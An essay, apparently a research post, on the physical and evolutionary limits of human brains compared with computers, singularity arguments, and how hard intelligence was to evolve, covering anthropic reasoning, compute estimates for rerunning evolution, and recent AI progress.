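The brain makes up about 2 percent of an adult's weight but uses 20 percent of the calories the body burns at rest, according to Scientific American's *The Physical Limits to Genius*. In a newborn it uses about 65 percent. Suzana Herculano-Houzel thinks this energy demand is why other apes' brains stopped growing. Gorillas, orangutans and chimpanzees have 20 to 40 billion neurons, which use about 9 percent of their calories, and they may already have to forage for eight hours a day. She argues that our ancestors escaped this limit about 1.5 million years ago by cooking, which releases more of the energy in food. The date is doubtful, since most of the clear evidence of regular fire use is less than 400,000 years old. But wherever the extra calories came from, the food supply had limited brain growth for reasons unrelated to thinking itself.

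A larger brain also has to pass through the birth canal. Human babies' heads barely fit, and many anthropologists think that upright walking kept the pelvis from widening. Holly Dunsworth and colleagues argued in 2012 that the mother's metabolism sets the limit instead. By late pregnancy she uses about twice as much energy as she normally would at rest, close to the most that anyone can sustain for months. Either way, a newborn's brain is less than a third of its adult size, so most of its growth happens during childhood. In 2014 Christopher Kuzawa and colleagues found that children's bodies grow most slowly around the age when their brains use the most glucose. The brain's energy use may therefore be one reason that human childhood lasts so long. Computers can be made larger without these constraints from birth and childhood.

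### Why neurons can't be much faster or smaller

A neuron signals with a spike, a pulse of voltage that lasts about a thousandth of a second. The cell then needs a moment to recover, so even fast neurons rarely fire more than a few hundred times a second. Neurons in the cortex average only a few spikes a second, partly because energy is limited. Peter Lennie calculated in 2003 that the human brain has enough energy for only about 1 percent of its cortical neurons to be strongly active at once.

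Spikes travel along axons, the fibres that connect neurons, at up to about 120 metres per second, and much more slowly in thin ones. Speed grows roughly with the square root of an axon's width. To carry signals twice as fast, an axon would have to be about four times as wide, use four times as much energy and fill sixteen times as much space. Myelin, a fatty insulation, adds speed more efficiently, but it also takes up space.

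Wiring becomes harder as brains grow. If each neuron connected to a fixed share of the others, doubling the number of neurons would quadruple the number of connections. Instead, neurons in larger brains connect to a smaller share of the others and signals take longer to arrive, yet axons still fill a growing part of the volume. The corpus callosum, the bundle of axons that joins the brain's two halves, can't simply expand to compensate, because that would push the halves apart and lengthen the paths between them. Large brains save wiring by grouping neurons with related functions and running few long connections between the groups. These long connections seem to matter, since Emiliano Santarnecchi found that people whose brain areas communicate more directly tend to have higher IQs. Edward Bullmore found a similar pattern for working memory, though in only 29 people.

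Smaller neurons would shorten the wiring, but noise keeps them from shrinking much further. A neuron produces a spike by opening ion channels, proteins that act as tiny gates in its membrane, and random heat motion sometimes opens one. A thick axon has so many channels that this makes no difference. In an axon 150 to 200 nanometres wide, one accidental opening can set off a false spike. Simon Laughlin and his collaborators calculated that the brain's thinnest axons probably already produce about six false spikes a second, and slightly thinner ones would produce more than 100. Stiffer channels would resist the heat better, but they would take more energy to open.

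Heat noise is a physical limit that also affects computer chips, but the size at which it becomes a problem depends on the components. Chips already had features 14 nanometres across when Scientific American compared them with axons. The limit on axon width therefore comes mostly from inherited design.

Gerhard Roth says that honeybees, octopuses, crows and mammals use the same basic circuit arrangement for vision, smell, navigation and memory, which he takes as a sign that brains have little room left to improve. Evolution may have found the best way to arrange neurons, but all four lineages started with neurons, so the similarity doesn't rule out that something other than neurons could work better. In Scientific American's *The Limits of Intelligence*, Laughlin doubts that brains face a hard limit like the speed of light. He expects each further investment in a brain to bring a smaller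 benefit.

### Ten bits per second

Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, estimate that people take in and act on information at only about 10 bits per second. A bit is the information in one choice between two equally likely options. A fast typist presses ten keys a second, and English is so predictable that each character carries about 1 bit, so the typist produces about 10 bits per second. Someone preparing to solve a Rubik's cube blindfolded has to identify one of about 2⁶⁵ arrangements, and one record holder did it in 5.5 seconds, or about 12 bits per second. A memory champion learned the order of a pack of cards in 12.74 seconds, or about 18 bits per second. By comparison, the cone cells in one eye can transmit about 1.6 billion bits per second, and a single neuron in the cortex can transmit about 10 bits per second.

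Zheng and Meister argue that human thinking is slow because people can think about only one thing at a time. Even chess grandmasters consider possible moves one after another. A shortage of neurons doesn't seem to explain the slowness. A simulated circuit of 2,000 neurons reproduces many features of simple decisions in monkeys, and the human prefrontal cortex has as many neurons as 5,000 fruit flies. The first nervous systems probably steered animals toward food, and an animal can go in only one direction at once, so it had no use for many simultaneous trains of thought. We may have inherited that arrangement. If so, one of the tightest limits on human thinking is an accident of history, but nobody has found what in the brain causes it.

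The speed of the body may also have limited the speed of human thought. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, discusses György Buzsáki's suggestion that the timing of brain rhythms matches the speed of muscles. Brain rhythms have similar frequencies in mammals whose brain sizes differ by a factor of thousands, and the proteins that make muscles contract are much the same in all of them. A brain much faster than its body would have gained little from the extra speed.

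The figure of 10 bits per second depends on what we count. In Case Western Reserve University's *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study estimating the human brain's information* (2025), the neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei calls the findings on conscious tasks "airtight" but notes that including unconscious processes such as walking could give much higher rates. *What Needs to be Known in Order to Perform a Meaningful Scientific* (2025) cites figures for speech of about 39 bits per second if we count sounds and 13 if we count words. Jiang adds that people might have a faster stream of thoughts that they never express, and that nobody has measured it. Paradromics, a brain implant company with a commercial interest in the answer, objects that simple tasks miss much of what the brain is doing.

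A bigger problem is that the rate of output is a poor measure of how much thinking went into it. A chess player who spends five minutes choosing among 30 legal moves produces about 5 bits, or less than 0.02 bits per second. A mathematician who works for a year to settle whether a conjecture is true produces one bit. Ten bits per second is a limit on how quickly people take in and express information, not on how hard a problem they can solve. A language model that writes 50 words a second produces 250 bits per second by the measure used for the typist, whether or not the text is any good.

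The estimate matters more for plans to connect brains to computers. Elon Musk has said his company Neuralink exists to give people a faster link to AI. Zheng and Meister predict that he would communicate through it at about 10 bits per second, no faster than he could by telephone. Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist quoted by Scientific American, agrees that neural engineering may never get around the limit. Jiang expects real gains from bypassing slow or damaged muscles, but diminishing gains once the delay comes from deciding what to say.

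### Why evolution hasn't already done it

In *The Wisdom of Nature* (2009), the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the neuroscientist Anders Sandberg propose testing any change meant to improve people by asking why evolution has not already made it. When nobody has a good answer, the change probably has a hidden drawback. In 1999, for example, Joe Tsien's laboratory altered a gene in mice so that they learned faster. Two years later, another group reported that the mice were also more sensitive to lasting pain.

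Bostrom and Sandberg describe three kinds of good answer to why evolution hasn't already made a given improvement, one of which is that the trade-offs have changed. The brain runs on about 20 watts, or 400 kilocalories a day. A mutation that increased this by a quarter would require another 100 kilocalories a day, about the energy in a banana. That might kill someone in a famine, but most people today could easily eat that much more. Natural selection could therefore have eliminated the mutation for a reason that no longer applies. The extra energy might not make anyone more intelligent, though. Breeding guppies for larger brains improved only some of their abilities.

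Another answer is that evolution's results don't match our goals. Selection favors traits that lead to more descendants, while people also value knowledge, health and happiness. In 2017, Augustine Kong and colleagues reported that Icelanders with more of the genetic variants associated with long education had fewer children, so these variants became slightly rarer during the 20th century. Suppose half of a population carries a variant that makes people better scholars but leads them to have 5 percent fewer children. After 50 generations, only about 7 percent would carry it, even if everyone valued scholarship.

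Evolution may also have had no path to the improvement. Electrical signals travel along copper wire nearly a million times faster than along the fastest axons, yet no animal has copper nerves. To grow them, a lineage would need ways to purify the metal, lay it down as wire, insulate it and connect it to cells that signal with ions. Each would be useless without the others, so selection could not have built them one at a time.

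The test is most useful for judging drugs, genetic changes and other alterations to existing brains, which may upset a balance that evolution produced. It gives much less reason to doubt that a computer could outperform a brain, because computers were never among the variations available to natural selection.

### Brains and computers

| | Human brain | Computers |
|---|---|---|
| Switching speed | A few hundred spikes a second at most | Several billion cycles a second |
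| Signal speed | Up to about 120 metres per second | About 100 million metres per second |
| Size | About 1.4 kilograms, inside a skull | Can fill a building |
| Copying | Each person has to learn from the beginning | A trained system can be duplicated exactly |
| Short-term memory | About seven items | Billions of items |
| Power | About 20 watts | Up to 700 watts for one Nvidia H100 chip |

The difference in switching speed overstates the computer's advantage, because the brain's neurons all work in parallel. *Artificial Stupidity* reports Bostrom's estimate that the brain performs at most 10¹⁷ operations per second. In 2020 Joseph Carlsmith judged it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ operations per second would be enough to match the brain, given the right software. The H100, an AI chip that Nvidia introduced in 2022, performs about 10¹⁵ simple operations per second. The brain does between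 35 and 3,500 times as much computation per unit of energy as the H100, depending on which estimate is right.

Wang (2026), in *How does the brain do more with less energy?*, says that the reason for the brain's energy efficiency is still unclear. Slow signals are probably part of it, since *Highly energy-efficient information-handling dynamics of the brain* notes that chips use enormous amounts of energy to reach gigahertz speeds. According to *On the spatiotemporal behavior in biology-mimicking computing systems* (2020), computers use only about 20 percent of their power for computing and the rest for transferring data. Communication also takes about four-fifths of the energy used by the human cortex.

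A computer can still use less energy than a brain for a particular task. Epoch AI, a research organization, estimated in 2025 that a typical ChatGPT question used about 0.3 watt-hours, excluding the energy for training. A brain uses that much in less than a minute, so ChatGPT would use less energy on a typical question than the brain of a person who took an hour to write the answer. Longer tasks can use far more energy than a typical question.

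Computers also store information more reliably. Zheng and Meister calculate that someone who memorized at a champion's rate, day and night for 100 years, would take in less than 4 gigabytes. The brain's synapses, the connections between its neurons, could hold up to about 50 terabytes if every combination of strengths were possible. So people seem to have far more storage than they can fill, unless the brain stores a great deal that they never consciously notice.

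Brains need far fewer words to learn a language than AI models do. A child may hear about 100 million words by age 13, whereas Meta trained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens, or pieces of words, which is roughly 100,000 times as much. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because a child also learns by seeing and handling things, with a brain that evolution has prepared for learning. Brains also grow from a single cell and partly repair themselves, which no computer does. But every child has to start learning from the beginning, while a copy of a trained AI system keeps what the original learned.

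### Just clever enough to begin

Human brains may also fall well short of what evolution could have produced, because civilization began first. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom writes that humans are probably "the stupidest possible biological species capable of starting a technological civilization". If intelligence rises slowly until a species can start a civilization, that species will reach the modern world before it becomes much cleverer, because technology develops much faster than brains evolve. At the average rate for hominins, brains would have grown by less than 4 cubic centimetres, or about 0.3 percent, in the 12,000 years since farming began.

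The argument depends on individual intelligence being the last requirement to be met. But farming began long after brains reached their modern size, and people could have evolved well beyond the necessary intelligence before the climate improved or enough knowledge accumulated. The argument also depends on intelligence having increased in small steps. If language caused a sudden jump, the first species with enough intelligence could have had far more than it needed.

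Even if humans are close to the minimum intelligence needed to start a civilization, the argument doesn't show how far that is from the maximum evolution can produce. The two might be close together if larger brains stop being a net advantage soon after the minimum. At least some improvement on the average person is possible, because some people are much cleverer than average without having enormous brains or eating more.

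Miles, in *We're as Smart as the Universe Gets*, argues that evolved minds anywhere will stay close to our level. He thinks that once shared ideas hold large groups together, natural selection has nothing left to act on, so intelligence stops rising. That claim is too strong, because selection continued after culture began. For example, it spread the ability to digest milk among adults in dairy-farming populations. Different species might also reach the point where shared ideas hold large groups together at different levels of intelligence. But selection doesn't have to favor intelligence, and in 20th-century Iceland it seems to have slightly disfavored long education. Miles may be right that a civilized species shouldn't expect evolution to make it much cleverer, but his argument doesn't apply to machines that engineers improve on purpose.

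### Limits that machines share

Signal delays and heat also limit machines. At 10 metres per second, a signal crosses most of a brain in a hundredth of a second. At 100 million metres per second, a signal travels 1,000 kilometres in that time, so a computer the size of France could be as well coordinated as a brain. If the computer ran a million times faster, however, its signals would have time to travel only one metre. A mind can therefore be enormous or extremely fast, but if it is both, its parts have to work largely on their own. With the brain's energy efficiency, doing the work of one brain a million times faster would take 20 megawatts, all of which the machine would have to remove as heat from a space about a metre across.

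Physics allows much more efficient computing than brains achieve. In 1961, the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit must release at least about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules of heat at body temperature. If the brain performs 10¹⁷ operations per second, each operation uses about 70,000 times that much energy. The real gap may be smaller, because one operation can erase many bits.

Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, doubts that self-improving machines would quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He grants for the sake of argument that they could approach human intelligence, but objects that further progress would get harder. American regulators approved more than 40 new drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s, after adjusting for inflation. Between 1971 and 2014, chipmakers kept doubling the number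 of transistors on a chip about every two years, but their research productivity fell eighteenfold. Thorstad argues that such declines come from the problems rather than the researchers, so using machines as researchers would not remove the difficulty.

He also points out that one slow step can limit the speed of a whole process. If nine-tenths of a process becomes instantaneous and the rest takes as long as before, the whole process is only ten times faster. Someone who thought faster still couldn't build a chip factory overnight. More computing power also may not bring a proportional gain in intelligence. In chess, Go, weather forecasting and protein folding, exponential growth in computing power has brought roughly linear gains in performance. The number of transistors in the best circuits grew about 33-million-fold in 50 years, but few people would say that computers became 33 million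 times more intelligent.

Thorstad uses this evidence against Bostrom, who models the growth of machine intelligence as design effort divided by the difficulty of improvement. Bostrom suggested that computers had doubled in capacity every 18 months with roughly constant effort, so improving them must have been getting easier. Thorstad replies that the effort grew enormously. In the most extreme version of Bostrom's model, intelligence increases a thousandfold in under 18 months. Thorstad is right that the history of computer chips doesn't support this.

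Diminishing returns don't slow progress if the amount of research grows quickly enough. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson make this case in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They define *r* as the number of times software doubles in capability when the total research effort put into it doubles. Suppose the software does the research, and twice the capability means twice as much research per day. If *r* is 2, each doubling requires about 1.4 times as much work as the last but takes only 70 percent as long. If *r* is one half, each doubling requires four times as much work and takes twice as long. Progress speeds up when *r* is above 1 and slows down when it is below. Eth and Davidson think *r* may well start above 1, though there is little data.

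Thorstad's own figures for chips suggest a high value of *r*, roughly 5, because research effort doubled about four times between 1971 and 2014 while the number of transistors doubled about 21 times. He could fairly answer that transistor counts don't measure intelligence. But his evidence from chess has a similar problem, because chess ratings use a logarithmic scale. A lead of 400 points corresponds to odds of about ten to one, so a steady rise in rating means the odds of beating a fixed opponent grow exponentially. Without a natural unit of intelligence, the same progress can look linear or exponential.

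Machines could pull far ahead of people without runaway growth, just by thinking at a human level much faster and in many copies. Bottlenecks are harder to dismiss. If a ten-year project consists of five years of thinking and five years of waiting for experiments, instantaneous thought only cuts it to five years. Faster thinking would help far more in mathematics, where there is usually nothing to wait for.

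## What artificial intelligence shows about how hard intelligence is to produce

A machine's advantages in speed and copying matter only if someone can give it a general mind. Long before any machine came close, some writers argued that people could do this because blind evolution had done it. This evolutionary argument for AI is weaker if human intelligence was a fluke. Now that engineers have built machines with some of the abilities of a general mind, we can also ask what we can learn about evolution from their success.

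### From evolution to engineering

Moravec (1976), in *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, started from the intelligence of octopuses and birds, which evolved separately from ours. He argued that if something has evolved, designing something equally good can't be impossibly hard, because evolution and engineering face the same problem and both work by trying many possibilities, keeping the best and combining them. Finding the best combination of 40 yes-or-no choices by trying every one takes about a trillion trials. If the choices form four groups of ten that can be tested separately, about 4,000 trials are enough. Evolution built in stages like this, from proteins to cells to organs, and engineers can too.

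Moravec thought the main obstacle was computing power. By his estimate, the human visual system performs 10,000 simple operations per second on whole images of a million points. A PDP-10, the standard research computer of the day, took 160 seconds to perform one such operation, so it was 1.6 million times too slow. He thought better electronics could close a roughly millionfold gap in ten years. He compared the problem to flight, which is very hard with a weak engine and fairly easy with a strong one. In *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3* (1998), he later estimated that the capacity of computers had been growing about ten million times as fast as the capacity of nervous systems grew during evolution.

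*Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), apparently by the AI pioneer John McCarthy, disputes that a lack of computing power was the problem. It argues that existing ideas might not produce human-level intelligence even with a billion times the processing power, and suggests that the computers of 1976 might already be fast enough with the right programs. Both men were partly right. Neural networks that researchers had understood since the 1980s became far more useful when they ran on much faster chips, but today's language models also rely on a design that dates only from 2017.

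Evolution needed billions of generations of billions of animals to make a bird, but engineers had working aeroplanes soon after engines became powerful enough for their weight, without repeating those trials. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* uses this history to answer the objection that engineers shouldn't expect to build quickly what took evolution so long.

Moravec also claimed that we shouldn't expect to find anything in nature that our technology can't build. That is clearly too strong, since nobody has ever made a bacterium from simple chemicals. Conversely, Shulman lists fire, supersonic flight and nuclear fission as things that are hard for evolution but fairly easy for people, who have theories and can plan ahead. He treats evolution as an upper bound on difficulty, because intelligent search should need less effort than blind search to find the same thing,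 though nobody knows how much less.

The philosopher David Chalmers stated the argument more formally in *The Singularity* (2010). His first premise is that evolution produced human-level intelligence, and his second is that if evolution could do it, then we can probably do it within centuries, unless a disaster or a decision to stop prevents us. He recognized that someone could reject the second premise by saying that evolution needed "an enormous amount of luck", so he suggested adding to the first that evolution produced intelligence "mechanically and nonmiraculously". Someone who believes in extraordinary luck then has to deny the first premise instead. This makes the argument tidier, but we can't tell from our existence alone whether the revised first premise is true.

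### Two versions of the argument

Shulman and Bostrom distinguish two versions of the argument. The first is about how difficult the problem is. If evolution could find a design for a general mind without extraordinary luck, such designs can't be very rare or well hidden, and engineers should be able to find one by some method of their own.

This version needs a separate reason to trust engineers. Evolution had an enormous number of trials, and people might lack the time or insight to match it even on a problem of moderate difficulty. But if we were confident that engineers could solve even problems too hard for evolution, we wouldn't need the evolutionary argument at all. The argument is most useful to someone who trusts engineers to match evolution but not to do much better.

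The second version relies less on human insight. Engineers could write a program that copies evolution, with digital creatures that vary, compete and reproduce, and run it on a computer fast enough to get through the relevant history in a reasonable time. They wouldn't have to understand the minds that resulted, but they would need enough computing power, and Shulman and Bostrom tried to calculate how much.

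Both versions assume that intelligence was not extraordinarily hard to evolve. Shulman and Bostrom compare two possibilities. In one, there is a smooth path from simple nervous systems to human minds, and most planets with life produce human-level intelligence. In the other, there is no such path, and only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life produces it. In either case, every evolved civilization would find that evolution had produced its ancestors, so an engineer could make Moravec's argument even on the rare planet in the second case, and would be badly wrong.

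### A coin toss and two rules

To decide how much we can infer from our own existence, we need a rule for reasoning about evidence that only observers can collect. Shulman and Bostrom compare the two best-known rules with a thought experiment. God tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he creates ten people in rooms numbered 1 to 10. If it lands tails, he creates a thousand people in rooms numbered 1 to 1,000. You are in one of the rooms, and you know all this.

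Under the Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA), you reason as if you were a random one of the people in the rooms, who are your reference class. Before you learn your room number, heads and tails are equally likely, since everyone is in a room either way. Then you learn that you are in room 7. You were certain to be in one of the first ten rooms if the coin landed heads, but had only a 1 percent chance of being there if it landed tails. Heads is therefore now 100 times as likely as tails, so its probability is 100/101.

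Under the Self-Indication Assumption (SIA), your existence is evidence for hypotheses on which more observers like you exist. Tails produces 100 times as many people, so before you learn your room number, tails is 100 times as likely as heads. Learning that you are in room 7 favors heads by the same factor, as before, so heads and tails become equally likely. You can also see this from the fact that ten people end up in the first ten rooms whichever way the coin lands.

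There is an argument for each rule. SSA fits the idea that the coin was fair and you were bound to find yourself in some room. But if God repeated the experiment many times and everyone bet on tails before learning their room number, about 99 percent of them would win, which matches the probability of tails under SIA.

If we apply SSA with evolved intelligent beings as the reference class, the fact that intelligence evolved here is no evidence about how hard it was to evolve. All such beings come from planets where it evolved, whether that happens on most living planets or on one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰. Under SIA, our existence is overwhelming evidence that intelligence evolves easily. There would be about 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times as many beings like us if it did, so our existence multiplies the odds of easy over hard evolution by about 10¹⁰⁰⁰. Even if biologists found evidence that favored the hard hypothesis by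 a trillion trillion to one, SIA would still favor easy evolution by about 10⁹⁷⁶ to one. Shulman and Bostrom note that a believer in SIA should happily bet ten billion dollars against a cent on easy evolution.

### How far to trust SIA

SIA favors hypotheses on which many observers have evidence like ours, including evidence that intelligence took 4.5 billion years to appear on their planet. It therefore doesn't favor the easiest possible evolution. If intelligence usually took 100 million years, there would be more civilizations but fewer late ones. We also see no sign of aliens. If civilizations were common and spread between stars, one might have reached Earth before humans could evolve. SIA therefore favors explanations on which many civilizations arise but few spread, for example because interstellar travel is practically impossible. Even someone who at first gave such explanations only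 a 0.1 percent chance would end up preferring them to the view that intelligence is extremely rare.

If computer simulations can be conscious, advanced civilizations might create far more observers with our experiences than evolution does. SIA would then make it very likely that we are simulated, unless we had been certain beforehand that we weren't. The number of such observers would depend mainly on how much of the universe's computing resources civilizations had claimed. A few civilizations per galaxy might claim nearly all of these resources, so SIA would give little reason to favor one civilization per star over a few per galaxy. It would still count overwhelmingly against the hypothesis that intelligence evolves on only one planet in 10¹⁰⁰⁰.

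Many people think no rule should give so strong an answer from so little biological evidence. Shulman calls the case from SIA "almost an a priori argument". Bostrom illustrated the problem in 2002 with a thought experiment about a presumptuous philosopher. Physicists have two theories that fit the evidence equally well, but one implies a trillion times as many observers as the other. Before they run an experiment to decide between them, the philosopher, reasoning from SIA, tells them not to bother because the theory with more observers is a trillion times as likely to be true. SIA also implies that if we give any probability above zero to a universe with infinitely many observers like us, we should become certain that we live in one.

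SSA also has a difficulty, because its answer depends on the reference class. If that class contains only people who have found themselves in the first ten rooms, learning your room number doesn't favor heads. There is no generally accepted way to choose the class.

### What SSA leaves open

Under SSA, we have to look for evidence that would have been different if intelligence were harder to evolve. Shulman gives the example of humans appearing in the first 1 percent of the time that Earth could support them. That would have been good evidence that intelligence is very easy to evolve, because even a single hard step would make the chance of appearing so early about one in a hundred. Humans actually appeared about four-fifths of the way through, so intelligence probably isn't very easy to evolve. But the limit on hard steps since our split from chimpanzees counts against the idea that our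 recent evolution required a long run of luck, and the separate evolution of clever animals counts against a barrier between the first nervous systems and minds like a crow's.

Luck could still have played a large part before nervous systems existed, or in whatever all these animals shared. The luck they shared need not be genetic. For example, brains grew much larger in several groups of mammals after the asteroid killed the large dinosaurs. If that growth required an impact big enough to remove the dinosaurs but small enough to spare the ancestors of mammals and birds, then elephants and ravens may owe their intelligence to the same lucky event as we do. Octopuses are less likely to have depended on it.

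Shulman and Bostrom conclude that SIA strongly supports the evolutionary argument, while SSA gives it perhaps moderate support. Chalmers, responding to them in *The Singularity: A Reply*, was fairly sympathetic to SIA but gave the evolutionary argument only a secondary role. He preferred to rely on the possibility of copying a brain in software, neuron by neuron. That argument starts from a working brain, so it doesn't matter how unlikely the brain was to evolve.

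### What it would cost to rerun evolution

Shulman and Bostrom estimated the computing power that the second version of the argument needs. They left out the evolution of cells and metabolism, since a computer can use electricity, and counted only neurons. About 10¹⁹ insects are alive at any time. If each has 100,000 neurons, as a fruit fly does, that makes 10²⁴ neurons. They multiplied this by ten to include all other animals. Humans before farming would have added fewer than 10¹⁸ neurons, or less than one ten-millionth of the total.

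Nervous systems have existed for less than a billion years. To simulate a billion years in one year, the computer has to run a billion times faster than life, so it does the work of 10²⁵ × 10⁹, or 10³⁴, neurons running at normal speed. The answer then depends on how much detail each neuron needs:

- A very simple model of a neuron takes about 1,000 operations per second, which gives a total of 10³⁷.
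- A model with realistic electrical behavior takes about 1.2 million, which gives about 10⁴⁰.
- A model that also represents the neuron's separate parts takes 1,000 to 10,000 times more, which gives up to about 10⁴⁴.
- A model that treats groups of neurons as units might take 100 to 1,000 times less than the simplest one, which gives 10³⁴ to 10³⁵.

These figures imply a range of 10³⁴ to 10⁴⁴ operations per second. Shulman and Bostrom give 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴, so their lower end seems to be a thousand times too low. It would be right only if a neuron needed just one operation every 1,000 seconds.

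The correction strengthens their conclusion. The fastest computer when they wrote performed 10¹⁶ operations per second, and ordinary computers were taking about 6.7 years to become ten times as powerful. At that pace, computing power would grow tenfold about 15 times in a century, just enough to reach 10³¹ operations per second. Reaching 10³⁴ would take about 120 years, and 10⁴⁴ almost 190. Even a million of Nvidia's H100 chips would perform only about 10²¹ operations per second.

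An engineer could skip much of this work. Much of natural selection goes into things like the endless contest between immune systems and parasites, and mutations that have always been fatal keep recurring. In dangerous places, animals often die before they can benefit from learning. An engineer could select only for intelligence and set tests that get harder in small steps. Shulman and Bostrom think this could reduce the computation needed by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude, and they know of no good way to narrow that range. But their figure doesn't include simulating the world in which the creatures live. If that world had to be realistic in every physical detail, no conceivable computer would be enough.

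### Cotra's anchor and real training runs

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, used a similar calculation to forecast when AI might transform the economy. She used biology to make several estimates of the computing needed to train such a system. Epoch AI explains that her "evolution anchor" is all the computing that nervous systems have done since the first neurons, and her "lifetime anchor" is the computing one human brain does as it matures. According to CeSIA, a French AI safety center, she assumed that about 10²¹ of our ancestors were alive at any time and that the average one computed about as much as a nematode worm. Her median for the evolution anchor was about 10⁴¹ operations.

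This number isn't directly comparable with Shulman and Bostrom's. Cotra's 10⁴¹ is a total number of operations, while their figures are rates that a computer would have to sustain for a year. A year has about 3 × 10⁷ seconds, so we can convert one into the other:

| | Total operations | Operations per second, if spread over one year |
|---|---|---|
| Shulman and Bostrom, upper end | 3 × 10⁵¹ | 10⁴⁴ |
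| Shulman and Bostrom, corrected lower end | 3 × 10⁴¹ | 10³⁴ |
| Cotra's evolution anchor | 10⁴¹ | 3 × 10³³ |
| Grok 4 (2025), estimated | 5 × 10²⁶ | 2 × 10¹⁹ |
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 4 × 10²⁵ | 10¹⁸ |
| A human brain's first 30 years | 10²⁴ | 3 × 10¹⁶ |

Cotra's figure is close to the corrected lower end. Someone who overlooked the difference in units would place it near the top of the published range.

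The last row assumes that a brain performs 10¹⁵ operations per second, as Carlsmith estimated. Readers can check the Llama figure from published facts. Training takes about six operations per token of text for each of the model's adjustable numbers, or weights. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model has 405 billion weights and learned from about 15 trillion tokens, which gives about 4 × 10²⁵ operations. Epoch AI estimated the figure for xAI's Grok 4, and most developers no longer publish their own. Training runs have used more operations than a brain performs in 30 years, but they remain far below Cotra's evolution anchor, which is about 200 trillion times the Grok 4 figure.

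Cotra meant the evolution anchor as an upper bound, but the selection effect can make it too low. Her estimate of 10⁴¹ operations covers one planet's history, and we know about that history because it produced intelligence. If only one planet in a thousand does so, someone who reran evolution from the start would need about a thousand attempts on average, or 10⁴⁴ operations. If only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ does, the calculation gives no useful upper bound.

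Her forecasts also depended on how quickly computing would grow. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reports that John Crox later compared them with real data and found that she had underestimated the yearly growth in effective compute, which counts better algorithms as well as more and cheaper chips.

### How engineers got this far

By late 2026, leading AI systems could do many things that Moravec would have counted as intelligent. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 97.6 percent of the problems in the hardest part of FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics. Results on unfamiliar tasks are less clear. ARC-AGI-3 puts a system into small game-like worlds without telling it the rules, and people can solve all of them. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reports that the same model scored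 62.7 percent with the standard software for connecting models to the test, and 99.9 percent with software that uses OpenAI's own methods of managing context. Open-ended research is harder still. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the questions behind two unpublished studies. The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both results.

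Developers built these systems without rerunning evolution. A language model starts with random weights and learns to predict the next token in a huge amount of text. After each batch, an algorithm called backpropagation calculates, for every weight at once, whether increasing it slightly would make the predictions better or worse. This takes only about three times as much computation as making the predictions. A mutation arises without such information, and is tested only by whether the animal that has it leaves more offspring. After the training on text, developers usually train the model further by rewarding good answers, such as correct solutions to mathematical problems.

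In 2010, Chalmers listed machine learning as one of several possible routes to artificial intelligence, though he thought nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms. Artificial evolution has contributed much less. In *The Role of Evolution in Machine Intelligence*, Hannun (2021) acknowledged that evolutionary algorithms had brought only limited improvements to the best machine learning and that few engineers used them to design networks. He still wanted more research on them, because a human child learns so quickly only with the help of a genome that took almost four billion years to evolve.

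Evolutionary search has since become more useful when combined with language models. In 2025 Google DeepMind introduced AlphaEvolve, in which a language model suggests changes to a computer program and the system keeps the versions that work best. It found a way to multiply certain 4 × 4 grids of numbers with 48 multiplications instead of 49. But the model was trained on a great deal of human code, so the changes it suggests are far from random.

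The first version of the evolutionary argument has therefore done much better than the second. Engineers have produced a lot of intelligence by their own methods, with about 14 orders of magnitude less computing than Cotra's anchor. This reduction is within the range Shulman and Bostrom thought possible, but it overstates how much more efficient the engineers were, because their systems learned from human writing, which evolution didn't have.

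### Whether this is a second origin

The success of AI is evidence about evolution that partly avoids the selection effect, because humans would exist whether or not they could build intelligent machines, just as they would exist whether or not crows were clever. Suppose engineers had a 60 percent chance of getting this far by now if methods for general reasoning are easy to find, and a 20 percent chance if such methods are extremely rare. Their success would then triple the odds that these methods are easy to find rather than extremely rare.

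But those percentages are invented, and for systems that learn from human text the two should probably be closer together. That text contains explanations, proofs and plans that people produced, so a good enough learner could pick up the results of human reasoning even if that reasoning were a one-in-10¹⁰⁰⁰ accident. A student who learns calculus from a textbook in a few months hasn't shown that calculus was easy to discover. Language models learn from human writing, so they aren't a second, independent origin of intelligence.

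Their designers also knew about brains. The first artificial neurons, in the 1940s, were simplified versions of real ones, and the layered structure of the networks that transformed computer vision came from studies of the visual cortex. So even a network trained without human text starts with a structure that first had to evolve in brains.

Systems that learn by playing against themselves are closer to an independent case. In 2017 David Silver and colleagues at DeepMind introduced AlphaZero, which was given the rules of chess but no human games or advice. It began with random moves, played millions of games against itself, and adjusted its network to predict which moves would turn out well and who would win. Within hours it was stronger than Stockfish, one of the best chess programs at the time. Thomas McGrath and colleagues (2022) found that the network had come to represent many concepts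 that human players use, such as the safety of the king.

AlphaZero suggests that a simple learning process can discover expert knowledge without a teacher, at least when success is easy to measure. But its designers supplied the rules, a perfect view of the board and a method of looking ahead. They also chose games that a computer can play millions of times. The program could only play those games, and strong play doesn't guarantee humanlike understanding. In 2022, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained an opponent to look for weaknesses in KataGo, a superhuman Go program that also learned from self-play. They found a trick that made it lose large groups of stones but wouldn't fool a good human player. A human amateur then used the trick to beat similar programs.

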